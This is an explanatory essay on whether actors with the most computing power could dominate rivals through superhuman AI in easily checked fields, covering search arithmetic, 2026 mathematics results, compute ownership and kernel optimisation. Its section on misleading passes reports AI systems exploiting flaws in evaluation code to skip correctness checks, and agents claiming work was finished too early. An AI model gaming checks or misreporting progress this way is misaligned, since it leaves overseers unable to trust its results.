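# The strategic value of superhuman AI in checkable domains for actors with the most computing power

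## Checkable domains, compute-rich actors and decisive advantage

A checkable domain is a field in which a quick, reliable procedure can determine whether a proposed answer is right, or at least better than the last one. This procedure is called the checker, and it may be a proof checker, a set of software tests, a timer or a simulator. Mathematics is the clearest case, and programming, chip design, codebreaking and parts of engineering qualify to a large extent. AI developers have trained their systems heavily in these fields because a machine can do the grading. Some researchers expect AI to become far better than people in these fields while remaining uneven elsewhere.

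This kind of training uses computing power, and a few companies and states have much more of it than anyone else. People disagree about whether these actors could use superhuman ability in mathematics and coding to dominate their rivals. The answer depends partly on how much of research, industry and war consists of problems a machine can score, and how much requires judgement, the ability to choose well when there is no quick and reliable way to score the choice.

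### Finding and checking

Multiplying 89 by 97 to get 8,633 takes a few seconds on paper. Finding those two primes from 8,633 alone takes longer. Someone who tries dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, will reach 89 on the twenty-fourth attempt, while someone told to try 89 needs only one division.

The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them widens quickly as the numbers grow. In early September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is a 260-digit product of two secret primes, one of a list of challenges for testing the widely used RSA encryption scheme. Anyone with the right calculator could confirm the claim with a single division, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* The previous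 challenge number to be factored, RSA-250, had taken roughly 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year) on tens of thousands of machines, by the figures in *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored it, told Scientific American that RSA-260 should take about three times as much computation. That would be about 8,000 core-years to find the factors, which a laptop can check in well under a second.

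Sudoku is a small example of a problem that is harder to solve than to check. The solver must fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box holds each digit from 1 to 9 once, and a hard puzzle leads to many false starts. Checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits in those 27 rows, columns and boxes.

Computer scientists study the gap under the name "P versus NP". NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, and P is the class for which it can also find an answer quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the reverse is true, as Bonato explains in *The P vs NP problem*. So factoring is hard with the methods people know, but a better method might make it easy.

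In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the consultant John Cook (2024) argues that an AI's errors are tolerable where verifying an answer is much easier than generating one, because the user can discard the failures. Mathematicians have long worked this way with differential equations. However they find a possible solution, they can check it by substituting it into the equation.

Many tasks lack this property. AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking the answer takes about as much work as computing it. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but learning whether it benefits a population would take years. Wei also observes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Reading a program for errors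 is tedious, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, each new program can be scored in moments. Which domains are checkable therefore depends partly on how much work has gone into building checkers.

A field is checkable when its answers can be verified easily and reliably. Having a definite right answer is not enough. Helen Toner uses chemistry as an example in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*. Whether a reaction pathway yields a given substance has a definite answer, but somebody has to run the experiment to get it. A reader can easily see whether a poem meets fixed constraints, even though no single poem is the right answer.

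### How much a pass guarantees

Checkers also differ in how closely a pass matches what the user wanted, with formal proof the strongest and human grading the weakest.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The theorem follows from its assumptions, in every case it covers | The formal statement may differ from what people meant, or have no practical use |
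| Key recovery | The key opens this message | The method may fail on longer keys |
| Timed code | The program ran at this speed on this machine | It may be slower on other inputs or hardware |
| Test suite | The program gave the right output on the tests | Untested inputs may break it |
| Simulator | The design works in the model | The world may differ from the model |
| Human grade | A person approved of the answer | The person may be mistaken, and another may disagree |

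The order of the top two rows is debatable. A proof covers every case at once, which no other checker can do, but a recovered key is what the codebreaker wants. Mathematicians can be right about an attack that doesn't let anyone read a message, as results that Anthropic shared with cryptographers in November 2026 show. The results concern lattice cryptography, a leading family of "post-quantum" ciphers, which cryptographers design to withstand future quantum computers. Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that attacks certain lattice problems in far fewer steps, for very large instances, than anyone had thought possible. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack needs vastly more computation against current standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The new attack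 matters because of how slowly security would grow if engineers scaled the ciphers up.

A program that returns nothing is very fast, so timing a program is only useful alongside a test that its output is correct, and the combined check is only as reliable as that test. Simulators can't account for anything their builders left out. Human graders can assess almost anything, but they are slow and expensive, and harder tasks require more specialised graders. Developers have tried to avoid these problems by having one AI model grade another. Toner points out that this is just as flexible but doesn't guarantee that the grade reflects what anyone cares about.

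Fidelity is only one of the properties that make a task easy to train on. Wei also lists agreement on what a good answer is, checks that take seconds, the ability to run many checks at once, and scores that rank better and worse attempts. War plans do badly on all of these. A plan's results may take years to appear, and the war happens only once. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, several American hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war while the Soviet Union still could not retaliate in kind. Pimpale recounts in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Most people are glad of that, but nobody can rerun the decade to see how a preventive war would have turned out.

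Alliances are, if anything, harder to assess. If a treaty holds for forty years without an attack, it may have deterred one, or nobody may have been planning one. Exercises and simulations of war plans have some value, but their scores depend on the assumptions of whoever wrote the rules.

### Actors and kinds of dominance

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. A compute-rich actor is a company or state that can use far more of it on a problem than its rivals can. Because the definition is relative, a cluster that was overwhelming three years ago may be ordinary now. A large national stock of chips also helps little if nobody can direct it at the problem. Compute matters especially in checkable domains because automated grading removes the need for human graders, who would otherwise limit the scale of training.

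The most demanding notion of what such an actor might gain is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted by Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis). This standard is also relative. According to the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be much harder than threatening destruction, since the dominant actor may have to be safe from every present and future attack.

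Complete world domination is hard to test for, so Pimpale uses a narrower definition. An actor has a decisive advantage if it can keep developing its own technology while stopping everyone else from developing anything stronger, and if it would plausibly be willing to do so. Bostrom treated ability and willingness separately, but Pimpale requires both because a weapon its owner would never use gives no advantage. For example, a pathogen that killed nearly everyone might suit a terrorist group, but a democracy could not seriously consider using it.

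Short of world domination there are at least three lesser kinds of dominance, and arguments about AI often slide between them.

- **Research:** an actor reaches important results well before its rivals, across many fields, and keeps doing so.
- **The economy:** it captures so much output, or so many of the markets others depend on, that competitors cannot recover. The research organisation RAND calls the self-reinforcing form of this a decisive economic advantage.
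- **War:** it can defeat or disarm its opponents at a price it is willing to pay.

These kinds of advantage need not go together. Mateusz notes that the United States was by every measure more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and counts all three interventions as failures. Prominent advocates of an AI race have nonetheless combined them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote of a "decisive economic and military advantage" as if it were a single thing. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, distinguished military superiority from economic leverage but treated them as two parts of one strategy.

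### The question as a conditional

Suppose AI is superhuman only where a machine can check the answers. What follows for the actor with the most compute?

The supposition is that AI is superhuman only in checkable domains. AI may still be useful elsewhere, but it is no better than capable humans at strategy, diplomacy, management and reading other people's intentions. This may not hold, since training on mathematics and code may also improve other skills, but assuming it isolates the value of checkable skill.

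To become dominant, the compute-rich actor must first use its compute to produce results that others cannot get. Money alone does not ensure this. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2048-bit RSA key, the minimum size now recommended, would take about ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260. An actor with a hundred times its rivals' hardware is no closer to doing this in practice, unless somebody finds a better method.

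Together, the results must then produce a lasting lead. Sixteen days after Lu's announcement, a researcher at Anthropic factored a larger number, RSA-896, with the help of the company's AI, Claude, and some idle graphics processors (Ivezic, 2026, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*). A difficult result may therefore become routine within a month. Finally, the lead has to give its owner power over rivals who can anticipate it, copy it, hide from it or strike back. If any step in this sequence fails, the actor will not achieve dominance.

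One position holds that checkable fields contain enough sources of power to give the actor with the most computing power a decisive advantage. Modern states and companies depend on software, chips and encryption, all of which machines can test. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to new ciphers at once, and observed that "nearly every other facet of modern technology" depends on cryptography (Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). An actor that kept such a discovery to itself might be able to read its rivals' secrets. The same skills could yield faster chips and better AI, and so more of the computing power that produced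 those skills. Training with automated grading also has no natural stopping point at human level, and Toner expects AI to surpass people by the most where such grading is available. On this view the actor does not need superhuman judgement, because competent generals, executives and diplomats already exist and would have much better tools to work with.

The opposing position is that decisive advantage depends on factors outside checkable domains. Critics whose objections Pimpale collects argue that a new weapon may require physical experiments, large amounts of power and other slow, costly inputs. Armed forces then have to fit it into what they already have, and it may fail on first use. Even a devastating attack might leave the victim able to launch a few nuclear weapons. Secrets also leak, and some advantages last only while they are secret, since a government that learns its messages are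 being read will change its ciphers. In the cryptography case, the companies reported their findings to the US government and plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. British officials saw "no immediate threat", according to a press report that Tsai quotes. People who hold this position also stress decisions about whom to tell about a discovery, how long to wait and whether to exploit it, as well as how a frightened rival will respond. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when, but they could not have used a checker to determine whether they chose well.

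## How computing power buys answers that can be checked

In checkable domains, an actor with a lot of computing power turns it into results by repeatedly proposing answers, checking them, keeping whatever works and revising the rest.

People can run this loop by hand. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at UCLA, asked ChatGPT to help prove that a 1983 method for finding the lowest point of a function always settles on an answer. The model kept producing wrong proofs that contained some correct steps. Ryu checked each attempt and fed the correct steps back with a new prompt. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Ryu had a proof of a simplified version after about twelve hours of work over three days, and the full proof took a few more days.

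Ryu's reading speed limited how many attempts the model could usefully make. That limit disappears if the model writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Thousands of copies of the loop can then run continuously, and nobody has to read the failed attempts.

Keeping partial results can greatly reduce the work needed to find an answer. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model has a one in ten chance of getting each step right. If the checker can check only the finished proof, the model will need about ten billion attempts at the whole proof on average. If it can check each step separately, the model will need about ten attempts per step, or a hundred in total. Real proofs are rarely this easy to divide, since a step can be correct without helping to complete the proof.

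### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 100 attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, 1,000 give 63%, and 10,000 give more than 99.9%. A machine that is rarely right will therefore almost always find a correct answer if it has a perfect checker and can make enough attempts.

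The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model often aren't. They may all try the same failing approach. If the model lacks an idea the problem requires, p may be close to zero, and extra attempts will only cost money.

For hard problems, the checker's error rate also has to be much lower than the model's success rate. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. On average, 1,000 attempts will then produce one right answer and about ten wrong ones that pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right. Making more attempts doesn't improve this share, because accepted right and wrong answers increase in the same proportion. A second check with the same error rate would raise the share to about 91%, provided the two checks make their mistakes independently.

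Compute also has diminishing returns when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that, of 1,000 open problems, the model solves 100 with probability 1 in 10 per attempt, 200 with probability 1 in 1,000, and 700 with probability 1 in a million. The expected numbers solved are as follows.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at 1 in 10 | Solved at 1 in 1,000 | Solved at 1 in a million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
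| 10 | 65 | 2 | 0 | 67 |
| 100 | 100 | 19 | 0 | 119 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 126 | 1 | 227 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 7 | 307 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 67 | 367 |

The first ten attempts per problem yield 67 solutions. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 attempts per problem yields only 60 more, although it requires up to 90 million further attempts across all problems.

An actor's advantage over a rival is also limited to problems in a certain range of difficulty. If one actor can make 1,000 attempts per problem and its rival can make 100, both will solve nearly all the problems where each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success, and neither will solve many where the chance is 1 in a million. The actor with more compute has a large advantage on the problems in between. When the chance is 1 in 1,000, for example, it has a 63% chance of solving the problem and its rival has about 10%. The value of a tenfold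 lead in compute therefore depends on how many important problems are in that range.

Parallel work can't shorten steps that have to happen one after another. By Amdahl's law, if a share s of a job is serial and N agents divide the rest perfectly, the job runs 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as it would with one agent. If 5% of the work is serial, 100 agents are about 17 times as fast as one, but 10,000 agents are only about 20 times as fast, because the serial part has not sped up and has become the bottleneck.

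### Why checkability helps twice

Developers can use a checker to train a model before it works on real problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. This raises p in the formula. The model can then use a checker while working on a real problem, which makes it worthwhile to increase n by making more attempts. The two effects compound. If training raises p from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, then 100 attempts are about as likely to succeed as 1,000 were before.

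Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, admitted in April 2026 to having underrated this double benefit. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" is software engineering), Greenblatt sorts tasks into three groups:

- tasks that the AI itself can check easily and cheaply as it works
- tasks that developers can readily check for training or evaluation, but that the AI can't easily check for itself
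- tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

One example from the middle group is a problem whose answer the developer knows but the model can't look up. Greenblatt thinks performance falls much further when the AI can no longer check its own work than when developers then lose the ability to check it too. If that is right, a checker helps most while the model is working, and an actor with plenty of compute can keep running the model with a checker long after training has finished.

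Greenblatt's explanation is that the AI can write tests and then spend a very long time improving its program against them. If it gets confused or makes a bad decision, a failed test will usually reveal the problem. Several AIs can also write tests separately to catch one another's omissions. The approach works best on software that programmers can improve piece by piece. It works less well when many processes run at once, or when the program depends on a clever algorithm that a long series of small repairs may never produce.

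Greenblatt measures the difference using the "time horizon", the length of task, in the time a person would need, at which an AI succeeds half the time. For public models at the start of March 2026, Greenblatt estimated a horizon of between a month and several years on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas, assuming the AI may spend about as much as a person would cost. This was roughly 20 times longer than the horizon on the standard task collection of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt had expected it to be about four times longer. The forecast for the end of 2026 was years to decades.

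These estimates are one researcher's guesses, based on demonstrations and personal trials, and they are much lower if the user needs reliability. Greenblatt expected the horizon for 90% success to be only hours or days at the end of the year. An actor with plenty of computing power can accept a 50% success rate when a failed attempt costs only money and the checker will detect the failure.

In the trials, Greenblatt gave AI agents two software projects that would each take people an estimated 3 to 30 person-years. Writing the initial guidance took an hour or two. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, so by these estimates they finished at most about a third of either project. One program came close to a commercial product or beat it in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other was impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The agents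 set poor priorities and tended to say they were finished too early, and Greenblatt had to remind them to continue and to clean up their code.

The AI systems did much worse at improving a piece of AI research that experts had already optimised. They made as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week. They had trouble finding good ideas and choosing among them, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt has not said exactly what the tasks were, so other researchers can't repeat them.

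### The mathematics results of 2026

The mathematics of 2026 gives a better public record of what the loop can do and what it costs. Around the start of August, OpenAI announced results on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* gives the cost of the tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) needed to find the solutions as roughly $2,000, apparently for all ten together. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, gave the figure as less than $2,000 for each problem. Even $2,000 per problem is less than many universities spend to send a mathematician to a conference. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent money on without finding a solution.

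A month later the company used far more computing power on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, working in parallel, took 88 hours to prove that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it.

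That is up to 880,000 agent-hours of searching, or about a century of work for one agent. The agents sent one another 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million.

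The Lean stage shows how a serial step limits the gain from more agents, because verification could begin only once there was a proof to verify. If OpenAI had used enough agents to make the search instant, the 105-hour project would still have taken 17 hours, about a sixth as long, unless someone had also sped up verification.

Human researchers also decided what the agents worked on. They gave some groups versions of the problem to prove and other groups versions to disprove. Then, in about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. This surprised the researchers, who moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. They used another AI system to collect each group's most useful insights, which they shared with the other groups. When a better-trained version of the model became available, they switched to it. Quanta Magazine traces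 the strategy to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians who had spent years developing an approach that most of their field was not using.

In October OpenAI published results that its model had produced with much less supervision. It had set the model about 4,000 problems, and the 722 manuscripts it published reported solutions or progress on 372 of them. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as settling special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000.

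The cost per solution should also include the failed attempts. About 234 full solutions out of 4,000 problems is a success rate of just under 6%. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 per full solution. That is still cheap for a problem that specialists had left open. The low success rate is also consistent with problems varying widely in difficulty, with a first pass solving the ones within reach. The mathematician Terence Tao told Quanta Magazine earlier in the year that AI was good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and described its results as scattered successes in "a big sea of unreported failures".

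The October batch included an advance on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich as saying that a human who had done this would receive an instant Fields Medal. When the article appeared, mathematicians had only begun to review the papers. Most of the October results took a single prompt, whereas skilled people helped direct the search on Navier–Stokes. Nobody has published a comparison that shows how much their help mattered.

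### When a pass is misleading

Repeated attempts to pass a checker can find flaws in it as well as correct answers. Suppose that on each attempt, a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem correctly and a 1 in 100 chance of finding a loophole. About ten in eleven passing answers will then come from the loophole. Training makes this worse because it rewards any answer that passed, which makes the loophole more common in later attempts.

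In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI system had written kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than the usual versions. Kernels are the small, heavily used programs that carry out basic operations on an AI chip. Outside programmers tried them and found that some of the gains were not real. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

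A check can also work as intended and still miss important faults. In 2025 METR gave the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged none of it ready to add to the projects without changes. Typical faults were missing documentation, inadequate tests and code that would be hard to maintain. In 2026 METR asked the maintainers of several projects to review AI-written changes that had passed a popular benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half. Redwood Research reported a similar result from Greenblatt's two large projects, where code quality was low even though the agents had spent a long time working to pass tests.

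Such untidy code still has value, and may be good enough if the buyer needs the program to work for only a week. But if dozens of people have to maintain it for ten years, the tests have left out much of what the buyer is paying for. More compute will improve what the tests measure, but may not improve the rest.

Formal proof leaves much less room for either problem, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

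Without a formal proof, answers can be checked only as fast as human experts can review them. In February 2026 OpenAI tested an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research problems chosen by specialists. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review". The company thought at least five of its attempts were probably right. Experts rejected another that it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

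Lean also can't check whether an idea is new. Mathematicians who read the August results complained that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*. OpenAI said it would make small updates to the paper. The missing credit may not matter much to an actor seeking power, since a borrowed idea works as well as an original one. But the borrowing matters for forecasting, because a model that excels at combining published ideas may do less well in a field where nobody has published the necessary ones.

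### Who has the compute

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how much compute the leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in units equivalent to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
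| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The median estimate puts OpenAI's computing power about 10% above Google DeepMind's, a lead well within the uncertainty. In the search formula, 10% more attempts would raise a 63% chance of success to 67%. OpenAI has nearly three times as much computing power as SpaceXAI, which would raise the same chance to about 94% if their models were equally good and each company put all its chips on the problem. No company does that, and about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users.

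Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's total. Google alone has about a quarter (some 5 million H100 equivalents), while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. If Google put all its chips into one effort, it would have almost three times as much compute as OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but it would have to turn away its cloud customers and switch off much of its own business. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five leading developers together probably used less than half of the world's total. A determined buyer or government might therefore still obtain a good deal of capacity.

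The gap between countries is much larger than the gap between the leading American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, or a little over a million H100 equivalents. That is less than OpenAI alone was using, although the estimate leaves out smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chinese chip production will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

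Yet a search on the scale of the one for the Navier–Stokes proof does not need a large share of anyone's chips. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, or nearly $6 million an hour, so the proof cost roughly as much as an hour of that spending. Many governments, companies and even universities could have paid for the same search, but they could not have bought the model, which OpenAI had not released and described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra.

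## Better kernels, chips and data centres

An actor with a lot of computing power can use AI to get more out of its own machines. Kernels suit the search loop because a computer can compare a new kernel's output with that of a trusted version and then time the new kernel. The computing time saved can be used for more search. How far this widens a lead depends on the size of the savings, whether they continue, and slower work such as building factories and data centres.

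### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is a well-documented example. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, an engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. The first program can be crude, but it has to run. The system then repeats five steps:

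1. It draws a "parent" program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others for inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt, usually with their scores and any advice from the engineer.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The system applies the edit and scores the new program, starting with easy tests so that bad candidates fail cheaply.
5. It stores the new program and its scores in the database, where later rounds can build on them.

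The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because the best program so far may not lead to further improvements. The edits came from two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one that produced many ideas and a stronger one that occasionally produced better ideas.

Novikov and colleagues tested how much the stored programs helped by running a version that gave the model the same starting program every time. This version did worse on both of the mathematical tasks they tried, for the same amount of compute. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from its models, where an earlier Google system needed millions, so it can use about 100 compute-hours to score a single candidate. Most organisations would consider that a lot of computing for one check, but Google can run many of them at once. The system can't work on problems where someone has to do the experiments by hand.

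### What Google saved

One early success was in assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory may have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula that ranks the available machines for each job. Google tested it in a simulator built from past workloads, then on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not used in its search, and then rolled it out across all its data centres. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator's results, which is good evidence that the simulator was measuring the right thing.

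AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel for multiplying large matrices, an operation that makes up much of the computation in training a language model. The kernel divides each multiplication into smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing block sizes that made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues write that this took days instead of several months of engineering, but Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says the engineering would have taken weeks.

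The hardware result was modest. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), Google's own AI chip, and the chip's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement, so the benefit was finding it earlier.

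A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. It had also taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small, fast store of data. Similar work had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it cut by 20% the amount of data written to storage for each unit a user asked to save. Its results also suggested ways to shrink the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. Outside Google, the chip-making start-up Substrate used it to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, several times faster. The announcement lists selected successes without the number of failed searches, so it can't show how useful a typical search is.

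### Why a faster part can make little difference

The kernel became 23% faster, but training time fell by only 1%. Amdahl's law, which also limited the gain from adding agents to the Navier–Stokes search, explains the difference. Suppose a job takes time T, and someone makes a part that accounts for a fraction f of that time run s times as fast. The rest still takes (1 − f)T, while the improved part now takes fT/s. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

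overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

For Google's kernel, s is 1.23, so the kernel now takes 1/1.23, or about 81%, of its former time, a saving of about 19%. If that saving is 1% of all training time, the kernel must have accounted for about 0.01/0.19, or roughly 5%, of training time. Even a kernel that took no time at all would make training less than 6% faster.

Some operations take up much more of the total time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, measured how chips in some of Alibaba's data centres spent their time while running AI models for users. One form of attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others, took 36% of the time spent on the 30 operations studied, and the top five operations together took about 64%. The table applies Amdahl's law to these shares.

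| Part improved | Share of time | Overall speed-up if 1.23 times as fast | If twice as fast | If it took no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's matrix kernel | 5% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Alibaba's main attention operation | 36% | 1.07 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| Alibaba's top five operations | 64% | 1.14 | 1.47 | 2.78 |

The right-hand column is out of reach because every chip has a maximum rate of arithmetic and a maximum rate of moving data. Yang and colleagues used these limits to calculate the shortest possible time for each operation, and asked six AI coding agents to write the kernels. The best agent's kernels reached about 11% of the hardware's limit, and none of the agents matched the kernels Alibaba already used. Some of the code that passed the correctness test relied on ready-made library functions, a milder form of the loopholes in Sakana's kernels. A specialised agent with a library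 of optimisation advice did much better, and beat Alibaba's hand-tuned kernels on both attention operations it tried.

Experts had already optimised the most important kernels, leaving little to gain. In *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an agent at the chip company Nvidia worked on attention for seven days without human help. It explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 successive versions. The final kernel was up to 3.5% faster than the one in Nvidia's own library, though in some settings the difference was too small to measure reliably. If an operation takes 36% of the time, making it 3.5% faster saves about 1.2% of the total. But on a newer kind of attention that fewer experts had worked on, the agent's kernel was up to 4.1 times as fast as the existing one.

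Expert guidance still helped in these tests. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation*, Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that agents given directions and good examples by specialists wrote faster kernels than agents working alone. All these tests used models from before autumn 2026, so current models may need less help.

The biggest reported saving came from work on many parts of a system at once. *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had rewritten the kernels that run the company's models for users. Together with the model's other kernel work, this cut the cost of serving users by 20%, so the same budget could serve 25% more. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on a small "draft" model that predicts the next few tokens for the main model to check together. These experiments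 made text generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI hasn't said how much of either gain its engineers could have achieved without the model.

### Whether the gains compound

Each saving frees computing power that can go into finding the next one, but the total gain may still be limited. Suppose the first round of improvements adds 10% to an actor's original capacity, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The first four rounds then add 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%, which comes to 18.75%, and the total never exceeds 20% however many rounds follow.

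If the first round adds g to capacity and each later round adds r times as much as the one before, the total gain approaches g/(1 − r) when r is below 1. With g at 10% and r at 0.9, capacity eventually doubles, though it takes about seven rounds to achieve half of that gain. If r is 1 or more, the total gain has no limit in this formula, although the hardware would impose one.

The easiest improvements tend to be found first, which lowers r, but better models find improvements that earlier ones missed, which raises it. Extra computing power for the search probably matters less. A week of kernel search costs very little compared with 1% of Google's computing bill, so Google could have paid for the next search without the savings from the last. Estimating r would require data on the gains from successive rounds across the same fleet of machines, which none of these companies has published.

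*KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, reports that a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes many existing optimisations useless. Meta's experts used to take two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for each type of chip, and its AI system now takes hours. Much of the benefit is that new chips become productive sooner, so an actor has to repeat the work for each generation to keep benefiting.

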